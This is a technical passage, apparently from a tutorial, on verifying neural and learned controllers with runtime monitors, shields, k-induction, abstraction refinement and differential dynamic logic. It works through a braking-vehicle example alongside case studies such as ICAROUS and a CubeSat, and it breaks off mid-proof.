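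Gross used SpeAR to check written requirements, AGREE to check contracts between components, and Simulink Design Verifier to check a detailed design model. SpeAR and AGREE both rely on JKind, a model checker that uses k-induction. Two limits for each of four wheels gave eight properties to prove. SpeAR proved all eight for the fallback controller, the monitor and the combined system in under a second, and AGREE did so in about 16 seconds. As expected, both tools found that the unverified controller on its own could violate the properties. Proving each component separately and using the results as assumptions about the others kept the number of states manageable.

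The proofs worked because the two wheel limits involve only simple arithmetic. The monitor compares each command with a maximum, adds the resulting change in speed to the current speed, and compares the sum with another maximum. The proofs did not involve the satellite's physics, and Gross could leave out the fallback controller's earlier calculations because the controller's final step reduces any excessive command to the limit.

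The other requirements depend on how the satellite turns, and its equations of motion multiply variables such as orientation and rotation speed. None of the three tools supported this nonlinear arithmetic. The switching rule in the braking example squares the speed, so the tools could not have handled it directly either. Simulink Design Verifier proved the eight properties for the monitor in 23 seconds, but returned "undecided" for the combined controller because of nonlinear terms. Gross suspected that this result was partly due to a bug. Like a timeout, "undecided" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The tools also had no way to verify requirements such as settling time or overshoot.

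*Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat* (Gross, Clark and colleagues, 2016) accurately describes the properties it proves as limits on the actuators. These limits protect the wheel motors whatever the learned controller commands, provided that the wheels are not already spinning too fast when the system starts. They do not ensure that the satellite points the right way. Simulation could not settle that question either, because trying every pair of starting and final orientations in whole degrees would take about 760 million years at 11 seconds per simulation.

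### k-induction on a neural docking controller

A proof that assumes the network may take any permitted action can't show that the network ever finishes its task, because the permitted actions include doing nothing useful. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, instead applied k-induction to the network itself. Their network steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions, without a monitor. They ran the checks with Marabou, a verifier that can analyze the individual units of a network.

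The goal was to prove that the spacecraft eventually moves towards its target. Its distance from the target does not always shrink, since it may first have to turn around. The proof therefore shows that after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed small amount. The speed cannot keep falling forever, because it cannot drop below zero, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer.

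The original network had two layers of 256 units. For many starting regions, Marabou found counterexamples at every k tried. In one, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target and turned back only after many steps. The researchers then reduced the layers to 20 units each and changed the training rewards to favour more direct routes.

For the new network, they divided the starting states into 25 regions and split a region further whenever Marabou timed out. A timeout meant the query was too large to solve at once and left open whether the property held in that region. They proved the property in all 71 resulting regions, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took over an hour. Regions near the target were the hardest.

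This is weaker than a proof that the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues left to future work the proof that once the spacecraft starts moving towards the target, it keeps getting closer. The checks also covered only positions within 25 m and speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis, so the argument assumes that the spacecraft stays within those bounds. The proof applies to a single set of weights, unlike the CubeSat proof, which holds for any network.

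They also tried dividing the states into a grid and tracking which cells could lead to which. The grid contained loops in which the spacecraft might circle forever, and making the cells smaller did not eliminate them. These loops don't necessarily correspond to real paths, because it may be that only some of the states in one cell lead to the next.

Another method gave a stronger result, a guarantee that the spacecraft stays safe and eventually docks. The team trained a second network to compute a number V for each state. V must be low in every starting state and high in every unsafe one, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the spacecraft docks. Under these conditions, the spacecraft can never become unsafe, since V would have to rise. It must also dock eventually, because V has a lower limit. "V is low" is an inductive invariant, found by training instead of by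 an engineer. The team used Marabou to check the conditions, added any counterexamples to the training data, and retrained the network until none remained.

Later research has developed this approach further than k-induction on networks. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) extends it to systems that behave randomly. A network learns a candidate proof from sampled behaviour, and a solver then checks it against the full model. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on checking such functions with a neural network verifier and training them to pass. Akinwande and colleagues verify the controller without such a function, but only for a fixed number of steps, as in bounded model checking.

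## Abstraction when the states are too many to list

Explicit search of the braking example could finish because a vehicle that starts at rest can reach only 543 combinations of position and speed. If the vehicle may start at any speed, or if its brakes vary slightly, position and speed can take any real value and no search can list them all. Engineers can still use a model checker by dividing the states into a finite number of groups and searching the groups. They call the resulting model an abstraction.

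### Dividing the states into cells

The simplest groups are the cells of a grid. Dividing the track from 0 to 100 m into 10 m steps and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s into 2 m/s steps gives 100 cells. Additional cells beyond 100 m cover the violations.

The abstraction must also specify which cells can follow each cell. For example, one cell covers positions from 60 to 70 m and speeds from 16 to 18 m/s. After one second of braking, a vehicle that started anywhere in this cell is between 74 and 86 m and moving at 12 to 14 m/s. That range overlaps the cells from 70 to 80 m and from 80 to 90 m, so the abstraction needs a transition to each. The model checker explores both transitions, just as it explores both commands of the learned controller.

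*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions that a conservative abstraction must satisfy. Every real state must lie in some cell. If f(s) is the state one step after s, then the successors of a cell C must together contain f(s) for every s in C. Every real run then has a matching run through the cells. A cell counts as bad if any state in it violates the property. If no run through the cells enters a bad cell, no real run reaches a violation, so a proof on the abstraction also holds for the real-valued model. A violation found on the abstraction might not occur in the real-valued model, because the abstraction can also contain runs that match no real one.

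An engineer can easily leave out a transition by accident. One who computed only where the centre of the cell goes would find that 65 m and 17 m/s leads to 80 m and 13 m/s, and would omit the transition to the cell from 70 to 80 m. But a vehicle in the same cell at 64 m and 16 m/s moves to 78 m, so the model would lack a real behaviour and verification could miss a crash. Peper and colleagues list three other common mistakes: using a grid that does not cover every state, translating the property into cells loosely, and deleting odd-looking behaviour without proving it impossible.

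For more complicated equations of motion, tools draw a box around all the places a cell can lead to and add a transition to every cell the box touches. If nobody knows the equations, engineers can simulate random states and record the transitions they observe, but this can miss rare ones. In one example, Peper and colleagues use 1,000 cells and 10,000 samples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that they have found every transition with a probability of at least 10%. But a random state falls in any given cell only 0.1% of the time, so no transition reaches 10% and the guarantee covers none of them. It does limit the combined probability of the missed transitions to under 10%, but that is far too weak for a safety proof. By the same formula, lowering the threshold to 0.1% would take at least 85 million samples.

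### False alarms and refinement

Suppose a vehicle is at 64 m, moving at 16 m/s, and brakes from now on. It needs 16²/8 = 32 m to stop, so it stops at 96 m. The coarse abstraction records only that the vehicle is between 60 and 70 m and moving at 16 to 18 m/s. In the worst case within that cell, a vehicle at 70 m moving at 18 m/s would stop at 110.5 m. The model checker therefore reports a violation, although the actual vehicle stops in time. Such a false alarm is called a spurious counterexample.

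A smaller cell gives a tighter bound on where the vehicle stops. For example, a vehicle braking from a position between 64 and 65 m, at 16 to 16.5 m/s, stops by 99.03 m. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automatically finds where smaller cells are needed.

1. Search the abstraction. If no run enters a bad cell, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, replay the reported run with real states. Take the real initial states in its first cell, compute where they go, and keep those that land in the run's next cell. Repeat this to the end of the run.
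3. If some real states remain at the end, the violation is real.
4. If none remain, the alarm is false. Split a cell where the replay failed, so that the abstraction loses this run, and return to step 1.

In the example, the reported run goes from the starting cell to the cell between 80 and 90 m, then past 100 m. The real vehicle is at 78 m after one second, so the replay fails. No vehicle from the starting cell could be past 98 m after two seconds. The abstraction allows this run because each step can start anywhere in a cell, including parts that the previous step could not have reached.

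This rounding can undo the benefit of a small starting cell. If every cell is 1 m by 0.5 m/s, rounding up to the cell edges adds 1.5 m over the first three seconds, and the abstract vehicle reaches 100.5 m. Position cells of 0.5 m avoid the rounding. But the slowest cell still contains both stationary vehicles and ones moving at almost 0.5 m/s, so an abstract vehicle can roll forward a few centimetres every second forever unless stationary vehicles have their own cell.

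*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes abstractions whose cells group states by whether certain conditions are true, rather than dividing them into boxes. The tool can start with no conditions and add them to eliminate false counterexamples, although longer ones may remain after each round. For the braking vehicle, the inductive invariant found earlier, x + v²/8 ≤ 100, would be enough as the only condition to prove that the vehicle stops in time, which the 100 boxes failed to do.

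When the cells are boxes, the number needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Covering the track with cells of 0.5 m by 0.5 m/s takes 8,000 cells instead of 100. Two vehicles that must avoid each other would need 64 million instead of 10,000. A drone with twelve state variables would need a trillion cells, even with only ten intervals per variable. CEGAR helps by splitting cells only where false alarms occur, but it may have to split most of them.

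### Computing a monitor from the model

So far, an engineer has supplied the switching rule and a tool has checked it. A similar search can produce the rule itself.

1. Start with the set S of all states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state in S.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more can be removed.

Each round replaces S with {s ∈ S : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ S}, where Post(s, a) contains every state that could follow s after a. Each state that remains at the end has at least one action that keeps the plant inside the set. A monitor that accepts only such actions is called a shield. It replaces a refused action with an accepted one, so it doesn't need a separate fallback controller.

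In the braking example, with positions in steps of half a metre and speeds in steps of 2 m/s up to 18 m/s, the procedure starts with 2,010 states. A vehicle at 60 m and 18 m/s passes 100 m only in the fifth second of braking, so the procedure removes that state in the fifth round. The sixth round removes nothing. The procedure removes 285 states in total, leaving exactly the 1,725 from which the vehicle can stop in time. At 10 m/s, the resulting shield lets the vehicle accelerate up to 71 m, whereas the first switching rule lets it accelerate up to 87.5 m, which is much too late to stop in time.

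The word "certain" in step 2 matters when something other than the controller influences the plant. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery drone that moves between squares of a city map while the wind may push it diagonally. Beside some buildings, the wind could blow the drone into a wall whichever way it flies, so the procedure removes those squares. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. (If no action is entirely safe, a shield can instead limit the probability of a violation.)

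In another experiment, a drone learned to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. With a shield, the learning drone never collided, even during training, and it learned the task much faster than without one. The unshielded drone collided many times before it learned to avoid collisions.

The idea of a supervisor that disables some of a controller's actions goes back to Ramadge and Wonham in 1987. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields under that name in 2015, for systems that respond continually to inputs. Researchers began applying them to reinforcement learning in 2018.

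### Enlarging the safe region during operation

In 2023, a group led from Graz University of Technology addressed the problem of needlessly small recoverable regions. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues compute a small region in advance and enlarge it during operation. When the untrusted controller proposes an action that would leave the region, the monitor forms a box around the state the action would lead to and tries to prove that the fallback controller is safe from every state in the box. If the proof succeeds, the monitor adds the box to the region and accepts the action.

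The method was tested on a simulated racing car on the Formula 1 track at Spielberg, with a conventional path-following program as the untrusted controller. The car had to stay on the track and leave the curbs within two time units whenever it touched them. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. During the race, each proof took less than a second, and an ordinary check of an action took about 10 milliseconds. The number of proofs fell to about 40 per lap as the region came to cover the car's usual path.

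In another experiment, the car drove 7.5 laps, or 15,000 control cycles, with no region computed in advance.

| Margin around the new state | Interventions by the fallback controller | Extensions of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

A larger box covers more new states if its proof succeeds, but it is also more likely to contain an unsafe state, which makes the proof fail. Coarse cells cause false alarms for the same reason.

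In 2025, Maderbacher and colleagues added a way to repair the fallback controller. They began with one that could only stop the car near the centre line. When this controller had no safe response to a new state, the tool tried short manoeuvres, such as turning to one heading, holding it and then turning to another. If it could prove that a manoeuvre led back into the region, it added the manoeuvre to the controller. Ten simulated laps with repair took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so they recommend making the repairs in a simulator before deployment.

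The guarantees apply to a very simple model of a car that can change speed instantly. Stopping therefore takes no distance, which removes the main difficulty of the braking example. The model also limits the car's heading to 36 values, 10 degrees apart. A real car's heading could be 5 degrees from the nearest value, which would move the car almost 9 cm sideways for every metre it travels. The model as described includes no margin for this error, so it leaves out real behaviour, and the proof would not apply to a real car without further work.

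### Obstacles that appear during operation

A shield protects only against the dangers in its model, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the small square that the robot can see into cells, 400 of them in the coarsest version. Any combination of cells could contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for each combination would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. The method instead computes one shield per cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle, and combines the shields for the cells where the robot sees obstacles.

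The combined shield first accepts only the actions that all the relevant individual shields accept. This can leave states with no accepted action, for example if one obstacle requires the robot to turn left and another requires it to turn right. The removal procedure then deletes those states and any others from which the robot could no longer avoid them. This is faster than computing a shield from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

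To allow for obstacles the robot cannot see yet, the shield also treats everything outside the visible square as a wall, so the robot always has a safe way to stay inside. If no valid shield exists for the robot's position in the next view, the robot keeps using the old one. This keeps it safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid, with cells 0.10 units wide, and 19 minutes for the finest, with cells 0.06 units wide. In 70 random navigation problems, updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it. The robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so many of these updates would come too late for a robot that could not pause. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, which a safety property does not rule out.

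### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Some grids record only positions, but hard braking can hurt passengers even if the vehicle hits nothing. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) computes shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It calculates these quantities from successive positions. If a vehicle moves from position 3 to 5 to 9 in two steps, its speed rises from 2 to 4 units per step, so its acceleration is 9 − 2·5 + 3 = 2.

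Speed depends on two positions, acceleration on three and jerk on four. The obvious solution is to run the removal procedure on sequences of positions instead of single ones, but if the vehicle can reach up to B positions in one step, each further position can multiply the number of sequences by B. Cano and colleagues store only the past positions, which saves one because the proposed action supplies the next. They prove that in some cases no shorter memory is enough.

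On a 40-by-40 grid with three limits, this saving reduced the computing time from 40 seconds to 1.9 and the memory from 2.4 GB to 0.2 GB. Another method checks the limits in order, starting with position and speed, and discards sequences that break an earlier one. On a larger grid where this eliminated about 90% of the candidates, the time fell from 48 seconds to 19. On two problems where it eliminated none, the time fell from 1.9 seconds to 1.4 in one and rose from 3.7 to 3.9 in the other. One of the ten test problems exceeded the one-minute time limit with every method. All of these models were simple vehicles on a flat grid, so the results are stronger evidence that the shortcuts are useful than that they are ready for a real car.

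### Writing a monitor or generating one

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand has to come up with a safety check, such as comparing the stopping distance with the space left, and the check may be wrong. Generating a shield requires only the model, the safety property and a suitable grid. If the new brakes are weaker, the engineer can change one number and run the program again. The size of the model limits this approach. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, and recommend leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination.

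A hand-written rule is usually shorter than a shield. The switching rule in the braking example is a single inequality, while the shield is a table with an entry for each of 1,725 states. This table is easy to compress because, at each speed, the shield allows acceleration only up to a certain position. Ten numbers are enough to represent it, including 98.5 m for a stationary vehicle and 42.5 m for one moving at 16 m/s. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates this kind of compression by merging neighbouring cells with the same accepted actions into larger rectangles. It stores the result as a decision tree, a sequence of simple comparisons, which accepts the same actions as the original shield in every state.

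Even a compact table doesn't show why the limit at 16 m/s is 42.5 m. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find automatically generated shields hard to interpret. While the system runs, their method produces small decision trees that explain which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why it refuses the others. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, but they do not replace it.

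A generated shield can also be more cautious than necessary. The procedure finds the most permissive shield for the grid, but Corsi and colleagues point out that a coarse grid can rule out safe actions or make it seem that no shield exists. The 1,725 states of the braking example are exact, because a vehicle starting from rest visits only half-metre positions and even-numbered speeds. With real-valued states and 10-metre cells, the shield would block many safe accelerations.

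Both kinds of monitor can fail if the real brakes are weaker than the model's. A generated shield also depends on the program that built the abstraction and removed the states, while a hand-written rule depends on the model checker that approved it. Engineers can rely less on the shield generator by checking its output with a separate program. For each remaining state, the checker confirms that the state is not bad, that the shield accepts at least one action, and that every accepted action leads to another remaining state. The checker needs only one pass through the table and can be far simpler than the generator, but it still needs a correct list of transitions.

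## Reading a counterexample and repairing the design

The model checker found a run that reaches a state beyond 100 m after 11 seconds of driving. The learned controller proposes acceleration every time, and the monitor accepts the first seven proposals without harm. The rest of the run goes as follows.

| Second | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | x + v²/8 (m) | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
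| 7 | 49 | 14 | 73.5 | Accepts acceleration |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 96 | Accepts acceleration |
| 9 | 81 | 18 | 121.5 | Refuses, so the vehicle brakes |
| 10 | 97 | 14 | 121.5 | Refuses, so the vehicle brakes |
| 11 | 109 | 10 | 121.5 | Too late: the vehicle has passed 100 m |

The violation appears at second 11, but by then the vehicle has been braking for two seconds. To find the mistake, an engineer can read the trace backwards to the last state from which the vehicle could still have stopped in time. The fourth column gives the point where the vehicle would come to rest if it braked from then on, which shows that the last such state is at second 8. One more second of acceleration moves the resting point from 96 m to 121.5 m, and braking can no longer prevent the violation.

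The monitor's arithmetic is correct, but its rule is flawed because it checks whether the vehicle could stop if it braked now, then lets it accelerate for a full second before the next check. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) remark in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that such counterexamples are easy to construct for safety rules that assume continuous control.

The first switching rule would be almost right if control were continuous. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) use nearly the same rule in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* for a car that must stop at a stop sign. Their controller reacts at the exact moment the car reaches its last braking point. They add that such a controller is difficult or impossible to build because its sensors would have to measure position and speed continuously.

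### Looking one cycle ahead

The monitor should instead check the state the vehicle will be in at the next decision. Let T be the cycle time, A the acceleration and B the braking. After accelerating for one cycle, the vehicle is at x + vT + AT²/2 and moving at v + AT. It then needs (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. The repaired switching rule accepts acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ 100.

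With the example's numbers, this becomes x + v + 1 + (v + 2)²/8 ≤ 100. At second 7 the left side is 96, so the monitor accepts. At second 8 it is 121.5, so the monitor refuses and the vehicle brakes from 64 m, stopping at 96 m. The network can still move the vehicle forward 1.5 m at a time until it stands at 99 m, where the monitor refuses permanently.

Quesel and colleagues derive the same rule in a different form, as the old rule plus an allowance for one cycle of acceleration:

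x + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT) ≤ 100.

The allowance grows with speed and with the cycle time. At 16 m/s it is 25.5 m in the example, but it would be 2.4 m if the monitor acted ten times a second.

Any repair needs a new search, because a change that removes one violation can leave others or create new ones. Here the new search reaches 399 states instead of 543, none beyond 99 m. A theorem prover can extend this result to all real-valued positions and speeds. The formula also explains the limits in the automatically generated shield. At 16 m/s, the vehicle travels 17 m during another second of acceleration and then needs 40.5 m to stop, which leaves 42.5 m.

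Checking one cycle ahead is enough only if the brakes respond at once. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for programming robots in which the monitor and the two controllers run as separate periodic programs. The fallback controller may therefore first act up to a full cycle after the monitor's decision, so the monitor checks two cycles ahead. In the braking example, such a monitor would block acceleration at second 7, when the vehicle could still stop at 73.5 m. Desai and colleagues note that a longer cycle makes the system more conservative, because the fallback controller stays in control for longer.

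Engineers can also derive switching conditions automatically. BC-Simplex, the method in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), computes them from a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. In tests with a neural controller on a simulated local power grid, these conditions triggered a switch only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

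### Why a fixed margin is a worse repair

Keeping the first switching rule but lowering its limit from 100 m to 95 m would be quicker, but the vehicle could still pass 100 m. The change removes the reported trace because the sum at second 8 is 96, so the monitor rejects further acceleration. But if the network accelerates for four seconds, brakes for one and then accelerates again, after ten seconds the vehicle is at 67 m and moving at 14 m/s. The sum is then 91.5, so the monitor allows another second of acceleration, and the vehicle comes to rest at 114 m.

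A margin of 22.5 m would be safe for a vehicle that starts at rest at 0 m. It equals the allowance at 14 m/s, the highest speed at which this monitor would still accept acceleration. But the margin is the same at every speed, so a vehicle that stopped at 78 m could never move again. The repaired rule would let it start from anywhere up to 98.5 m.

The margin needed also depends on the length of the track. If the limit were 1,000 m, a monitor with the same margin would let the vehicle accelerate while travelling at 50 m/s, and it would stop at 1,014 m. Quesel and colleagues point out that no constant margin is large enough for every case, because their claim covers arbitrarily high speeds.

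Breeden and colleagues compare global margins, which are the same in every state, with local ones, which depend on the state. They prove that the local margin is never larger than the global one for the same kind of condition. They simulated a wheeled vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation. The vehicle and spacecraft completed these tasks under the new, less cautious conditions in cases where they failed under an earlier condition with a global margin.

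### Wrong specification, wrong model or wrong design

The braking trace exposed a flaw in the design, but a trace can also come from a mistake in the model or in the property. Humphrey and Muñoz distinguish these three sources of error in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*. To tell them apart, an engineer can replay the trace on the real system or in a detailed simulator, with the same starting state and commands, and look for a step the real system could not take.

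| Result of the replay | Source of the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot take one of the steps | Model | Correct that step in the model |
| The system takes every step, and the outcome is acceptable | Specification | Restate the property |
| The system takes every step, and the outcome is unacceptable | Design | Change the design |

The simulator must not share the model's equations, or it will reproduce the model's errors. False alarms caused by coarse cells belong in the top row. Abstraction refinement automates their replay.

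A design can still be flawed even if its counterexample contains an impossible step. Suppose a limiter caps the real vehicle's speed at 14 m/s. The trace in the table above could not happen, because it requires the vehicle to reach 16 m/s. But if the engineer adds the limiter to the model and searches again, the first switching rule still fails. The vehicle reaches 77 m at second 9 and comes to rest at 101.5 m.

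A trace with strange numbers can also reveal a real design flaw. Quesel and colleagues show a counterexample that KeYmaera generated for a car whose controller could accelerate without restriction. If the units are metres and seconds, the car starts 23 m before the stop sign at 986 m/s, almost three times the speed of sound. The tool reports any values that break the property, even unrealistic ones, but a car at an ordinary speed would also run past the sign if it started close enough.

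In *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, Zhao and Rozier (2012) checked a requirement and found an error first in its specification and then in the design. They modelled a NASA concept for automated air traffic control. When two aircraft are less than a minute from coming too close, a ground system called TSAFE takes over from the human air traffic controller. The requirement was that a pilot must then not follow the air traffic controller's instructions.

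In the trace for Zhao and Rozier's original formula, the air traffic controller sent an instruction and then handed the aircraft to TSAFE, and the pilot carried out the instruction. The design allows this because an instruction from TSAFE would replace the earlier one. They therefore rewrote the formula to look for cases where no replacement arrives.

The model checker found a case in which TSAFE detects a conflict between aircraft 1 and aircraft 3 and decides that only aircraft 3 needs to change course. Just before TSAFE takes over, the air traffic controller sends an instruction to aircraft 1. TSAFE sends nothing to aircraft 1, so its pilot follows the outdated instruction and may fly back into conflict with aircraft 3. The designers responded by having TSAFE send a command to hold the current route in such cases.

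A mistake in the specification can also hide real counterexamples. Zhao and Rozier had assumed that moments without a TSAFE alert would keep recurring forever. Under that assumption, the property "every alert is eventually resolved" could not fail, however bad the design was. They discovered this by checking the property against a model that allows every conceivable behaviour and finding that it still held.

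### The ICAROUS study

In 2024, Humphrey and Muñoz checked part of ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for unmanned aircraft. ICAROUS coordinates safety functions, such as keeping clear of other aircraft and staying inside a geofence, and decides which part of the software directs the aircraft at each moment. It is not a neural controller, but it makes the same kind of decision as a Simplex monitor.

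A component called Cognition makes these decisions using handlers, which are small programs for tasks such as taking off, following the flight plan and landing. Each handler has a trigger, which is a true-or-false condition. When several triggers are true, Cognition runs the handler with the highest priority and turns off the one it replaces. The developers already knew of one fault, in which the flight-plan handler did not start by itself after takeoff, and had added code to start it manually.

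Humphrey and Muñoz modelled three components in Spin, a model checker for finite-state systems: Cognition; Guidance, which follows the aircraft's progress along its route; and the simulation program that runs both. They left out the Traffic Monitor, which predicts when other aircraft will come too close, and the Trajectory Manager, which plans routes around geofences. The model doesn't represent positions or other aircraft. The flight plan always has six waypoints, and the aircraft takes one to three time steps to reach each one, with the number chosen nondeterministically.

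When Humphrey and Muñoz simulated the model, the flight never ended. Spin found a run in which takeoff finishes and then Guidance and Cognition execute forever while every trigger stays false. This trace ends in a loop instead of a bad state because the violated property requires something to happen eventually. The flight-plan trigger required the mission status to be "flight", but nothing in the program set it to that value. They changed the takeoff handler to set the status when it finishes.

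The flight-plan handler now started, which revealed a fault that the missing trigger had hidden. The handler ran through its stages repeatedly and sent the flight plan each time, although it only needed to send it once. The counterexample showed that the trigger stayed true and that every stage reported success, which advanced the handler to the next stage. Humphrey and Muñoz moved the send command to the opening stage and made the main stage report that it was still in progress. They also added a variable that records whether the plan is engaged.

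The simulation then showed that the flight-plan handler's closing stage never ran. Spin's counterexample showed that when the landing handler took over, Cognition marked the flight-plan handler as done without running that stage. The fourth version of the model runs the stage first, and it satisfied all the desired properties. Spin could not finish checking that the aircraft visits all the waypoints in order, even with much more memory, so that check covered only the last two.

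Humphrey and Muñoz then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code and removed the manual start. This version passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests and failed one of the nine that involve the Traffic Monitor, which the model leaves out. They had not explained the failure when the study appeared, so the repair remains a proposal. The model also represents ICAROUS as it runs in a simulation, where one program calls each component in turn. On an aircraft, the components run in parallel, and their steps can interleave in ways the model does not cover.

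### Tools that explain traces and suggest repairs

The braking trace fits in a small table, but a trace of a larger system may contain hundreds of values at every step. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes a tool that puts red dots on the values that caused the property to fail. The tool needs only the trace and the property, so it is fast and works with any model checker. In the braking trace it would mark the position at second 11, but the engineer would still have to work back to the decision at second 8.

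*ModelWisdom* (2026) helps with that step for models written in TLA+, the language of the TLC model checker. It links each transition to the code behind it and uses a language model to summarize parts of the state graph. Some evidence suggests that engineers welcome such help. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at Bosch, all 13 participants agreed that an explained counterexample made them more confident that they understood the problem, and seven agreed that it could save time. These are opinions from a small group, and they are much weaker evidence of time savings than a measurement would be.

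Language models also benefit from concrete counterexamples. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to say which actions a device must take in a given state. After a wrong answer, the model had up to five more attempts. It corrected 12% of its wrong answers without feedback, 59% with only the requirement as feedback, and 97% with a counterexample.

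*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to chip designs. A language model receives the counterexample and proposes a repair, and a verifier checks the new design. This repeats until the verifier proves the design correct or the process reaches its attempt limit. In a case study, the method repaired a real bug in an arithmetic unit and proved the repaired design correct by k-induction. Checking each repair is essential because a language model that saw only the 11-second braking trace might well suggest the 5 m margin. The pipeline also generates the properties, so someone still has to check that they express what the designers want.

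### Likelihood and remaining faults

A trace shows that a failure is possible in the model, but not how likely it is. The braking trace requires nine consecutive proposals to accelerate. A network that chose at random would start with these nine proposals in one run out of 512, while a network trained to cover the track quickly might do so every time.

Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes control logic with about 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states. The logic had to set a signal whenever a measured value dropped below 10. In the counterexample, the value falls from above 10 to below 8 within one processing cycle, which Pakonen calls highly unlikely in the original context. Engineers may reasonably accept such a risk if the consequences are mild, but low probability is a poor reason to ignore a trace that depends on a learned controller, because retraining can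 make a rare sequence of commands common.

A single trace also doesn't show how many other faults remain. In the braking example, one flaw caused all 77 states beyond 100 m, and one repair removed them. In ICAROUS, repairing one fault uncovered another. An earlier study, *Verification Driven Development of ICAROUS* (2017), had found deadlocks and other undesired behaviour and led to improvements in the code.

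Even a completed search checks only the properties someone has written down. Humphrey and Muñoz wrote the property about the handler's closing stage only after they noticed in the simulation output that the stage never ran.

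## Proving the switching rule for continuous motion

The search that found no fault in the repaired switching rule covered only one starting state and one set of numbers. A proof that treats the acceleration A, the braking B and the cycle time T as symbols can cover every real-valued position and speed, and every vehicle of this kind.

### The vehicle as a program

Such a proof requires a language that can describe both the controller, which makes decisions at discrete moments, and the vehicle, which moves continuously. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is one such language, and the notation Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe comes from it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the few constructs that make up dL's programs and claims.

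| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := c | Set x to the value c |
| ?Q | Continue if Q is true, otherwise discard the run |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| [α]P | P is true after every run of α |
| ⟨α⟩P | P is true after at least one run of α |

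Quesel and colleagues use this notation for their car approaching a stop sign. If e is the point that the vehicle must not pass, the same model fits the braking example:

Ctrl = (?Rule; a := A) ∪ (a := −B) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0)

Plant = t := 0; (x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T)

The learned controller appears only as the free choice ∪. The monitor is the test ?Rule, which discards every run that accelerates when the switching rule is false. The last option in Ctrl lets a stopped vehicle stand still. In Plant, position changes at the rate v and speed at the rate a, while the condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking vehicle from reversing. The clock t limits the time between decisions to T seconds. Plant may also end sooner, so the claim covers every moment between decisions.

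Rule is the repaired switching rule in its general form:

x + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT) ≤ e.

The claim is that if A, B and T are positive, v is not negative and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e at the start, then [(Ctrl; Plant)*] x ≤ e. The claim covers vehicles already moving when the monitor starts, provided they can still stop in time.

### The proof for every A, B and T

The proof uses the same inductive invariant as the earlier one for a vehicle that only brakes, namely that the vehicle could still stop in time:

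v ≥ 0 and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The invariant is true at the start by assumption, and it implies that x is at most e. We must still show that one round of Ctrl and Plant preserves it. In dL, [α ∪ β]P is equivalent to [α]P ∧ [β]P, so the prover splits the round into one case for each option in Ctrl.

If the vehicle stands still, nothing changes. If it brakes, x changes at the rate v and v²/(2B) changes at the rate v·v′/B = v·(−B)/B = −v. These rates cancel, so x + v²/(2B) stays constant during braking for any B.

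If the vehicle accelerates, then after t seconds it is at x + vt + At²/2 and moving at v + At. The quantity in the invariant has become

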